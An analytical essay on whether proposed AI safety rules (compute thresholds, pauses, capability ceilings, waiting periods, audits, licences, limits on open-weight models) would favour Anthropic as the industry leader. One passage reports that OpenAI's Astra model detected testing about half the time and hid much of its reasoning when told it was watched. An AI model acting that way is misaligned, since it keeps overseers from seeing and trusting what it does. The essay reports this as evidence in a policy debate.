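A computing threshold is a fixed number of operations, but the price of an operation falls over time. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^25 operations then takes about seven million chip-hours and costs $14 million, while training with 10^26 operations costs $140 million. These illustrative figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments. If the price of computing halves every two years, the smaller training run will cost $3.5 million after four years and the larger one $35 million. Companies that could not afford to train such a model when legislators set the threshold will then be able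 to, and the law will cover them although they are no closer to the frontier than before.

This problem is worst where computation is the only condition, as in the EU. A company that can just afford a $14 million training run would spend more on a $20 million compliance programme than on training. Under California's law or Anthropic's framework, the revenue condition would still protect a small company from the heavier duties. But as computing gets cheaper, more companies will meet the computing condition, and in practice company size will decide who is covered.

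Better training methods create the opposite problem. Developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability, so a model below the threshold can eventually do what only models above it could do when the law passed. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering some companies that pose little danger and missing some that pose more. Raising it would exempt the small companies but also some capable models, and lowering it would cover more of both. A threshold based on capability would avoid this tradeoff, but someone would have to test every model that might exceed it, including those of companies it was meant to exempt.

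## Would rules that stop or slow training favour the leader?

Rules that stop or slow training delay a company more than they raise its costs. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a leader gains when its rivals' costs rise sufficiently more than its own. The equivalent test for a delay is to compare how long the rule delays the leader and how long it delays a follower. Many proposals would delay the leader for longer, because they apply only above a certain level of capability, which the leader reaches first.

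### A follower four months behind

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, and both advance at the same speed. The government then orders a six-month halt.

If all training stops for six months, the follower is still four months behind when the halt ends. Without the halt, it would have matched the leader's current model in month four. With the halt, it does so in month ten, so the leader's model goes unmatched for six months longer.

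The government might instead impose a capability ceiling that bans training any model more capable than the leader's current one. The leader stops at once, but the follower continues for four months until it reaches the ceiling, and the two companies are level when the ceiling lifts. If only the leader stops, the follower catches up in month four and keeps going, so the leader ends two months behind.

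One formula covers all these cases:

lag afterwards = lag before − (months the leader stops − months the follower stops)

| Rule | Leader stops for | Follower stops for | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training stops | 6 months | 6 months | Follower 4 months behind |
| Ceiling at the leader's level | 6 months | 2 months | Level |
| Only the leader stops | 6 months | 0 months | Follower 2 months ahead |
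| Only the follower stops | 0 months | 6 months | Follower 10 months behind |

A general halt preserves the lead without widening it, so it helps the leader only if a rival might otherwise have overtaken it. PitchBook's analysts put the half-life of a lead at six to twelve months. If that means an even chance of losing first place within that time, the leader can expect to spend about 4.3 of the next six months in front with a six-month half-life, or about 5.1 with a twelve-month one. A six-month halt guarantees all six and leaves the company in front when training resumes, but the company also gives up six months of improvements it could have sold.

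The example leaves out what companies do while they wait. A ban on large training runs wouldn't stop researchers from testing ideas on small models and saving the results. Anthropic is doing this during its own delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei, in the notes to his November essay, expects small-scale research to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If the leader's researchers saved up three months' worth of progress during the halt and the follower's only one month's worth, the follower would be six months behind soon after training resumed. But a follower can also learn from a better model that already exists, for example by training its own model on the better model's outputs, which is called distillation.

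Chips ordered before the halt would keep arriving during it. The company with the most new chips, which may not be the leader, could then start the largest training run when the halt ended. Customers would also have six more months to build their procedures around today's best model.

Cash reserves could matter most. If a follower had nine months of cash and planned to release its next model in month five, a six-month halt would delay the release to month eleven, two months after its money ran out. The leader would then profit from the kind of exit that Hviid and Olczak describe. Investors might keep the follower going if they knew when the halt would end. The follower would also save money on training if it could get out of its computing contracts.

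### A general moratorium

Amodei opposes a pause, the rule that would best preserve the current ranking of American companies. In his November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He had already said in September that pacing did not mean halting training.

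Some of Anthropic's safety-minded critics do want a halt. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy plans, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. He says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the government should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk from AI very small will take many years of slower development.

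Amodei's opposition to a halt is evidence against the idea that he simply wants to freeze the market while his company is ahead, but it doesn't prove that he is disinterested. Anthropic needs growth to pay for its infrastructure commitments, and its shareholders might gain less from leading a market that had stopped improving than from a close race in one that was growing quickly.

The start date could make a moratorium much more favourable to the leader. Suppose the law bans new training runs for six months but lets companies finish those they have begun. A leader that started a run just before the deadline might make four months of progress during the halt, while a follower that had not started made none. A four-month lag would then double to eight. An observer should therefore check who has a large run under way when a bill's date is set. Anthropic moved its next run later, whereas a company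 seeking this advantage would start early. But Congress was never likely to pass a law that quickly, so Anthropic gave up little chance of the advantage by delaying.

An exemption for existing models also helps the leader, which would have the best model to sell during a pause in training. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. If the government also withdrew models above a certain capability, the leader would lose its best product, and its customers might move to a follower whose model was just below the limit.

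### Capability ceilings and a ban on superintelligence

The best-known early proposal for a pause was a capability ceiling. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so the pause would have kept the company at that level while others caught up. Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI that month, signed the letter. He had warned about AI for years and may have signed for that reason alone, but xAI, a follower, had the most to gain from the pause.

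A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would set a ceiling well above present models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one. Suppose the leader would reach that ceiling in 24 months and the follower in 28. The ban would change little for two years, and then the leader alone would have the most capable legal model for four months. After that, both companies could sell equally capable models and would have to compete on price, reliability and service.

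A ceiling on model capability would be bad for a company whose main advantage is having the best model, because models at the ceiling would become a commodity, as DuPont's CFCs did. A company with cheap computing or loyal customers might do well. The harm to the leader could begin before anyone reached the ceiling, because investors would pay less for a lead they knew had to end.

OpenAI has proposed a ceiling that would rise over time. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would mainly require that people can monitor what the models are doing.

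The first developer to reach a threshold would have to wait until it met the requirement, while its followers caught up. A developer that could already meet the requirement wouldn't have to wait, but OpenAI may not be able to meet it yet. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A company that wanted only its rivals to fail would probably have chosen a different requirement, unless it knew that their models were even harder to monitor.

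The choice of measure could favour particular companies more than the level of the limit does. OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). But he has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. Under a limit on perplexity alone, a company that improved its models through better prediction would have to stop, while one that improved them through better reasoning could continue. OpenAI's use of other evaluations would reduce this problem.

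Nobody can yet tell who would gain from OpenAI's plan, because it doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without verification, only honest companies would stop. OpenAI wrote that shared standards are needed so that cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage, but a standard that nobody enforces wouldn't protect them.

### A cap on computing

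A computing cap limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model. It takes away the advantage of having more chips but not of having better methods.

Suppose better methods halve the operations needed for a given result every year. A follower whose methods are four months out of date needs about 26 per cent more operations than the leader for the same result. Normally it can pay for them, spending $1.26 billion where the leader spends $1 billion. If the leader is already at the cap, the follower can't legally use the extra operations, and it stays behind until its methods improve.

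A cap would therefore suit a leader with good methods and limited money, and hurt a rich follower. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, although one might expect Anthropic, which rents much of its computing from Google, to like a rule that stopped Google from using its greater resources. His preference is modest evidence against the charge. But Anthropic has also bought a lot of future computing capacity, and under a cap it couldn't use all of it for larger training runs.

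An exemption for existing models would again change the result, this time in the leader's favour. If the leader had trained its present model with three times the permitted number of operations and could keep selling it, a follower with equally good methods couldn't match it within the cap. At the same rate of improvement, methods would take about 19 months to become three times as efficient. Until then, the cap would protect the leader from every company that obeyed it, including those that could easily have afforded the training.

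### Blocking models whose safety lags behind

Instead of a computing cap, Amodei would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An expert agency would choose the thresholds, and he suggests no figures. A developer that met the safety standard could continue, so each company's delay would depend on how much safety work it had left.

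Suppose meeting the standard takes six months. If the leader has already done the work and the follower starts only when it reaches the threshold, the leader loses no time and the follower's lag grows from four months to ten. If neither has done the work, the leader has to stop at the threshold for six months. The follower can start the same work immediately, while its model is still approaching the threshold, so after six months both companies continue from the same level. The same rule can therefore add six months to the leader's lead or eliminate it.

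This proposal could favour Anthropic more easily than Amodei's others. The staff Anthropic has moved to safety work came mostly from the teams that train and run its models, according to Mynavi News (2026). If a law later required such work, Anthropic would have done some of it early, like the textile companies that had already bought modern machines. An agency standard that closely matched what Anthropic already does would be one of Yandle's grounds for suspicion.

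Two things weaken this suspicion for now. Anthropic delayed its next model because it wanted better safety and security first, so in November it didn't yet meet its own standard for that model. Amodei also describes publishing safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them, which would shorten a follower's delay. Who benefits depends largely on how strict the standard is. The blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate", and a standard that satisfied him might stop the leader first.

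### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A frontier developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. A regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The wait restricts research but, unlike a halt, doesn't in itself keep the new model from customers.

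Suppose that each new model speeds up research by 20 per cent and that a new one normally arrives every 120 days. These figures are illustrative, not Amodei's. If researchers have to work with the old model for 90 days before they can use the new one, they get one day's work done each day instead of 1.2, so they lose 0.2 × 90 = 18 days of research at the old model's speed. With the new model, they can make up the loss in 18 ÷ 1.2 = 15 days, so the next model arrives after 135 days instead of 120.

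For a wait of w days and a speed-up of g, the delay is gw/(1 + g), provided the wait ends before the next model is finished. The table shows how the delay varies.

| Speed-up from each new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

It's unclear which row is closest to the truth. The evaluator METR found that capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer. METR measured the combined effect of several models, so each new one probably contributed less. Anthropic redacted most of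 the evidence that METR found most informative.

The more a company relies on its own models for research, the more the wait slows it down. The same 90-day wait might delay a heavily automated leader by 30 days and a less automated rival by 15. Anthropic may be ahead in automating its research, and if so, the rule would delay it more than its competitors. Almost any of the other rules would better suit a company that wanted to burden its rivals.

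A follower below the level that triggers the wait loses no time. With a 20 per cent speed-up, it gains 15 days on the leader with each new model, so it would need eight models, or about three years, to make up a four-month lag. Before then, it would probably get close enough to trigger the rule too. How far it could catch up depends on how lawmakers define the trigger. Mynavi News describes the proposal as covering frontier models with a large gain in capability. If that means a gain over the best existing model, only the leading company waits. If it means a gain over the developer's own previous model, all frontier developers wait, and the follower stays four months behind.

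If the wait applied only to the company that made the new model, a follower could buy access and use it for research while the leader could not. The leader could refuse to sell to competitors, but might struggle to identify them. To prevent followers from gaining this advantage, the law would also have to restrict what customers do with the model.

Weak enforcement would harm any company that obeyed the rule. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, so inspectors have something to look for. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether engineers had asked a new model to help with its successor. The exemption for safety work makes cheating even easier, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. A leader that expected to obey the rule would therefore want strong inspection, and Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is consistent with both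 that motive and concern for safety.

### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic has accepted some of these burdens without any guarantee that its rivals will share them. It is delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic has also put off the full internal use of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, and when a model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones.

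A delay of this kind sets back only the leader. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would cut its lead roughly in half, not counting the small-scale research that continued. If the two companies were level, Anthropic would fall about six weeks behind. The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back much less, by about 2.3 days per model if each model speeds up research by 20 per cent. Amodei acknowledges that this wait is far shorter than the one he wants in law.

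Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the company considers its safety work finished. The prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since it said so in a prospectus.

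These releases are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies pretrain a model months before they sell it. A run that slipped from November to January would affect products in 2027, not those of autumn 2026. The complaint about verification is stronger, because an outsider can't tell a deliberate six-week delay from a project that was running late anyway.

Share prices don't show whether such rules would favour the leader either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei's essay came out, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index provider was adding it. Even without that buying, a rise could mean that investors thought the delay was harmless, that they expected a law that would raise the company's profits, or that they were glad the company was being careful.

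An earlier delay seems to have set the developer back more. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A four-month delay is long enough for a follower four months behind to catch up.

Anthropic also gets something in return for these delays. Some of the extra security protects its trained models from theft, which would let a competitor catch up quickly. Amodei says many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and that other companies take notice when candidates give them this reason. These benefits make up for some of what Anthropic loses in a six-week delay, though perhaps not all of it.

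The delay partly answers a criticism of the September essay. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had committed only to letting outsiders inspect its work, and that slowing down always depended on others. In November Anthropic slowed down alone, though only slightly and on terms it could change.

Suppose Congress made all frontier developers wait 90 days. With a 20 per cent speed-up, Anthropic's delay would rise from 2.3 days per model to 15, an increase of 12.7 days. A rival that doesn't currently wait would be delayed by the full 15 days. The law would therefore improve Anthropic's relative position by 2.3 days per model, but Anthropic could gain the same 2.3 days by dropping its voluntary wait. The waiting period thus offers very little support for the charge that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs.

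OpenAI also paused alone in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing what other labs were doing. In 2025, as 80,000 Hours notes, OpenAI had written into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

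### Rivals outside American law

An American rule would not stop Chinese developers. If the American lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei says, a six-month halt in the United States alone would cut it to between zero and six months. The waiting period would reduce the lead much more slowly. If each model sped up research by 20 per cent, American companies would lose 15 days in every 135, or about 41 days a year, so a six-month lead would last about four and a half years. If each model doubled the speed of research, they would lose about 100 days a year, and the same lead would last less than two years. These estimates assume that Chinese developers would otherwise advance at the same speed as American ones.

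Foreign competition also limits what the leader can earn from a rule that burdens its American rivals. If American companies raised prices, some customers would switch to cheap Chinese models. Exempt supply has the same effect in Salop and Scheffman's model, but here the exempt Chinese companies would improve their products as well as sell more of them, so those products would become better substitutes the longer the slowdown lasted.

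People who take the danger seriously disagree about how much delay the American lead allows. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he considers necessary, so he wants an international agreement. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States could manage the risk of losing it. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

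Amodei's answer is to slow China too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. He would also limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. If these measures slowed Chinese developers by about 11 per cent, they would offset a 90-day American wait in the 20 per cent example.

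Of Amodei's proposals, the export controls most clearly raise rivals' costs. They make computing scarcer for foreign competitors and cost Anthropic little, so a company interested only in profit would want them whether or not anyone slowed down. There may also be good national security reasons for them, but it's odd that critics so often cite the waiting period as their example of self-interest when the export controls are a better one.

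An international speed limit would restrain the United States as well. According to Infobae, Amodei compared the idea in September to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and thought it barely possible. If every developer in both countries had to wait equally long, China would remain six to twelve months behind, and the Global Times' complaint that the plan protects American dominance would have some basis. But if the wait applied only to models that advanced the world's frontier, Chinese companies could catch up before it affected them. Whether China gained or lost would therefore depend on which models the wait covered, as it would for followers within the United States.

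### Do slower rules still serve those on top?

Critics can accept all these calculations and still argue that a slowdown helps the leading companies, because challengers would have fewer chances to overtake them with a new training method or an unexpectedly good model. The leaders could also earn money from each model for longer before having to replace it.

A waiting period could raise a developer's profits by letting each model earn money for longer before it is replaced. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and then earns $10 million a day after running costs. If its maker replaces it after 120 days, it earns $1.2 billion, for a profit of $200 million. If a waiting period stretches this to 135 days without adding to development costs, it earns $1.35 billion and the profit rises to $350 million. Every frontier developer could gain in this way, including the one whose lead was shrinking.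 This is a better argument than the claim that the wait would cripple Anthropic's closest rivals.

The argument depends on prices. If daily earnings fell by just over 11 per cent, to about $8.9 million, the gain would disappear. Such a fall is quite possible under a rule that slows only the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under such a rule, companies below that level could continue at full speed, and the leaders would soon have more competitors selling cheaper models nearly as good as theirs.

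Tech Trenches objects that a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same testing, evaluators and waiting as Anthropic, but with a fraction of the money. This is a fair concern about testing and evaluators, but less so about waiting. A laboratory that hasn't reached the frontier doesn't have to wait, and one that has just reached it loses fewer days than Anthropic if it relies less on its own models for research. A small company could still be worse off if its investors lost patience sooner.

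Rules that stop or slow training would freeze the leaders' advantage, as critics fear, only if they also applied to the challengers. A general moratorium would do that, particularly if it let companies finish training runs they had already begun. So would a block on unsafe models that used Anthropic's existing practices as its standard. A ceiling or waiting period that applied only at the frontier would let the challengers catch up.

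## Would licences, audits and limits on open models favour the leader?

Many proposals would let companies keep training and releasing frontier models if they met conditions such as passing a test or admitting outside evaluators. Meeting a condition may cost a company money once, once per model, or each time someone uses the model. In Salop and Scheffman's model, only a cost that grows with use raises prices directly. A cost per company or per model can still help the leader if it delays a rival's next model, drives the rival out or discourages newcomers. Nearly all the conditions that Amodei proposes would impose costs per company or per model, so any effect on competition would come mostly from delaying rivals' models and discouraging newcomers.

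### Risk assessments and tests

Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, a large developer would assess its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would report on all four every six months, which is a fixed cost, and produce a summary with each markedly more capable model, which is a cost per model. According to Hot Air, Amodei's November outline would have developers share the most sensitive material with evaluators or regulators, but they would not necessarily have to publish it.

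How much a company spends on these assessments depends partly on how honest it is. The blogger thezvi has learned a lot from the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish, but he doubts that a law could describe a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. A company that writes a thin report saves its engineers' time, so a vague requirement burdens conscientious companies most, whether or not they are leaders. Anthropic's framework would partly remedy this by having an outside evaluator publish a review of whether the report was rigorous and its redactions were justified.

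Mandatory testing burdens a company more through delay than expense. In Anthropic's June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass inspection before they carry passengers. If every new model had to wait 30 days for its result, a follower would stay as far behind as before. But a queue could make the wait unequal. If an agency tested one model at a time, took 30 days over each, and received models from three companies in the same week, one company could release its model after 30 days and another only after 90. The leader might usually be first in the queue, but its model would also be the first with some new ability, which testers might need longer to assess.

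The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to have CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The deadline protects followers from a long queue, but it also rewards any company that submits a model when the testers are busy. Hiring more testers would work better, since with three teams, all three companies in the example would wait 30 days.

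Amodei wants the government to be able to block models as well as test them, which would be a new restriction on his own company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current policy does not require a model to qualify for release, and the company withdrew its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. This counts against the claim that Amodei wants the law to require only what Anthropic already does.

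The penalty for failing could still favour a leader. One option in Anthropic's framework is to bar a company that breaks the rules from releasing further frontier models until it corrects the violation. Officials would restrict models already on sale only in extreme cases. A company with the best model could withstand a ban on new releases for some months, while a follower with an ageing model would lose customers every week. A daily fine proportional to revenue would put more equal pressure on both. Anthropic also suggests limiting the agency to a list of specific violations, requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and giving developers a fast appeal to the courts. These limits would make it harder for officials to favour one company, though a fast appeal helps a small developer only if it can afford the lawyers.

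### Licences

Amodei's November outline would license testers and evaluators, not developers. A licence for developers, which Altman proposed in 2023, would threaten competition more. Applying is a fixed cost that a newcomer has to pay before it earns anything, and established companies would probably receive their licences when the scheme began. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, writing for Townhall, recalls the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

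The airline case shows the risk of licences that leave officials a lot of discretion. If officials can ask whether the market needs another airline, they can turn away a safe one. That is harder if they must license every applicant that meets published safety conditions. But nobody knows yet how to write complete safety conditions for frontier AI, so an AI licence would leave officials considerable discretion for some time.

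A licence may also help a leader even if its cost alone wouldn't keep anyone out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a market with an established developer, a possible entrant, and a customer that builds a product on one of their AI models. The entrant comes in only if it would win the customer and its operating profit would exceed the cost of entry. Under certain conditions, when that cost is intermediate, the established developer does best by excluding the entrant.

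An example with invented numbers shows why the range matters. Suppose the entrant expects an operating profit of $300 million, and the established developer can cut this to $240 million by offering the customer better terms. If entry costs $100 million, the entrant comes in anyway. If a licence raises the cost to $250 million, the better terms keep the entrant out, though it would still come in without them. The paper doesn't estimate real costs, so we can't use it to work out how expensive a licence would have to be to have this effect.

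Licensing the testers could create a bottleneck. If only two organisations had licences and the largest developers had booked both, a follower would have to wait or pay more. The government could prevent this by reserving some of the testers' time for smaller developers, or by doing the tests itself.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

A third-party audit would require a developer to give an outside evaluator its unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks. Most of the audit's cost is fixed, and a follower would find it harder to bear than the leader would, particularly if the follower kept poor records.

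Anthropic's framework includes measures that would reduce the difference between the leader and its followers. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. A common industry fund or the government could pay them. A follower would then get an evaluator as good as the leader's, and Anthropic would lose any advantage from having worked with particular evaluators for longer. But the framework presents random assignment and pooled funding only as possibilities, and a bill without them would favour large companies more.

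Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which officials examine large banks from within. The main burden on the company is the time its staff spend helping the evaluators. If three evaluators took up the time of three employees, a developer with 76 staff would lose 4 per cent of its staff time, and Anthropic, with about 5,300, would lose 0.06 per cent. Lawmakers could make the burden more even by basing the number of evaluators on how many frontier models a company trains.

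The leader has more to lose than its followers if an audit leaks secrets. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide and working around that is expensive and annoying. An evaluator who later joined a follower could bring methods that took the leader years to find. The framework would forbid evaluators to copy or disclose secrets, and it suggests a cooling-off period before they change jobs. These precautions protect the leader but make the work less attractive to the few people able to do it.

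### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the trained parameters a thief would need to copy to run it. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect them against outsiders and disloyal staff, test their defences regularly, and report the results. Most of this is a large fixed cost. A developer that rents computing from a big cloud company can rely on it for some of the protection, but one with its own data centre has to build it all.

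Protection against theft is also worth most to the company with the best model. A follower might have to pay for defences even though thieves would rather steal the leader's model. The framework allows for this by scaling the security requirement to the consequences of a theft, so a model with fewer dangerous abilities would need less protection.

The proposals against distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, are more one-sided. Under the framework, large developers would monitor for unauthorised distillation of their models and have channels for reporting what they found to the government and one another. Followers would lose a cheap way to catch up, while the leader would lose nothing because it has no better model to copy. Whether distillation was unauthorised would also depend largely on the leader's own terms of service, so a public duty would help enforce a private contract.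 The safety reason for the proposals is that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But lawmakers could address that risk with a duty limited to attempts to extract dangerous abilities, and leave the rest to contract law.

### Standards that copy one company's practice

Suppose two developers each spend $50 million a year on safety work that is equally effective but organised differently. If the law prescribes one developer's methods, that company pays nothing more, while the other might spend another $30 million on new tests and training. The favoured company would gain mainly if this extra work took engineers away from its rival's next model. If the law specifies only what the tests must establish, neither company has to change its methods.

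The companies' published safety policies are similar in outline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments to test models at set times and in ways that don't understate their abilities, and to stop development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. METR also stresses that each policy is unique and reflects its own approach to managing risk. A law requiring every developer to have a policy of this general kind would change little for the companies METR compared, but detailed rules on thresholds and test methods could force most of them to rebuild their policies. METR doesn't estimate the cost of switching from one policy to another, which critics would need to know before claiming that a standard based on Anthropic's policy would seriously hurt the others.

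The June framework mostly lets developers choose how to evaluate each danger, though they would have to explain their method and the standards they rely on. Anthropic may also have to do extra work to comply. When California passed SB 53, thezvi notes, the company wrote a separate compliance framework alongside its existing policy. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic will submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". The separate framework also suggests that California hadn't simply turned Anthropic's policy into law.

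The risk of copying is greater later, when an agency has to fill in the details. In a passage that Hot Air quotes, Amodei hopes that Anthropic's experience will "demonstrate to lawmakers how safety-based pacing might work in practice". Yandle thought most officials want to make their own jobs easier. If Anthropic has the only working example, such officials may adopt it without anyone lobbying them.

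### Open-weight models

Safety rules would affect developers of open-weight models differently from other developers, because they can't monitor or recall a model after publishing it. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can see that someone is using it to plan a cyberattack and close the account. If it later discovers a dangerous ability, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. People who have downloaded an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't stop them.

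Some duties would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights. Nobody could obey an order to restrict access to an open model already in use, or to monitor every request made to it. Even a neutral test could give equally capable models different results. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would assess whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, taking active safeguards into account. A closed model might pass because its developer's servers block dangerous requests, while an open model with the same abilities might fail because users can switch the blocking off. The framework's duties for developers include no separate rules for open models.

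How much such a ban would affect competition depends on how close open models are to the best closed ones. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points.

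Other measures give different answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that in October the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show. If that also applied to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Hot Air, by contrast, cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that China's Moonshot AI published in November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

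Open models put pressure on prices because any company with suitable computers can host them, and the hosts compete with one another as well as with closed models. Hot Air says that Chinese open models are up to 30 times cheaper. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth, and that competition for customers was intensifying. If they are right, open models are now close substitutes for an important part of what Anthropic sells. By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, restricting open models would benefit closed developers more than almost any duty that applied to all of those developers.

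The gain would build up slowly, because people would keep the open models they already had. If new open releases stopped today and closed models kept improving, the best open model would go from four months behind to 16 months behind in a year. An American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to publish. It would first hurt American open developers, and many of their users might switch to Chinese models. To protect the closed companies' prices, the government would probably also have to stop American businesses from hosting or using Chinese models. Such a clause in a safety bill could be a sign of protectionism, although a government worried about security might want one too.

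Erickson thinks Meta is the most exposed competitor, because Anthropic and OpenAI can't buy its open models or outspend it. He says those models are about four months behind and would catch up unless Washington prevented it. Epoch's estimates give no sign that open models in general were catching up, since the later estimate shows a slightly larger gap. Audits would be unlikely to ruin Meta, which by Erickson's account made more than $60 billion in profit last year. Its exposure would come from rules that it couldn't obey while still publishing model weights, however much it spent.

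There is a good safety case for treating open models differently once they can help people do great harm, because a mistaken release can't be undone. The case is much weaker for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, since blocking it would burden its developer and prevent little harm. Open models also have safety benefits. In July, for example, Hugging Face needed one to analyse an attack on its site.

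A fairer rule would test an open model with its safeguards removed and compare it with the open models already available. If the new model added a serious danger, its developer could delay publication until defences were ready. Open models lag behind closed ones in cyber abilities, which gives defenders some of this time, since they can use closed models to find and repair software flaws before anyone can exploit them with an open model. Open developers would still lose customers during a delay, but they could stay in business. For an ability against which no defence exists, such as help with certain biological weapons, the delay might never end, which would make the rule a ban.

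Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He believes that Amodei is sincere and that such a law would slow the industry down. It would certainly hurt the leader, because competitors could run its best public model on the day it came out. But it would also spread dangerous abilities immediately. And because Gold would exempt internal models, a leader could keep its best model private and use it for research.

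### Audits or liability?

In his main economic argument, Erickson compares audits with civil liability, a company's duty to compensate people it harms. He writes that a large company can easily afford the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up can't, whereas liability grows with what a product does and "would cost Anthropic". He found it telling that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability. The column ends with a disclosure that Anthropic's Claude assembled the argument and wrote nearly all of the column.

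The contrast is broadly right about total costs. Suppose AI products cause an average of one cent of harm per thousand requests, and companies have to pay for all of it. A developer with ten times as many requests pays ten times as much. Every developer still pays the same per request, so this liability works like the ten-cent fee in Salop and Scheffman's model. That fee can't profit the leader, whereas an audit can keep out a newcomer.

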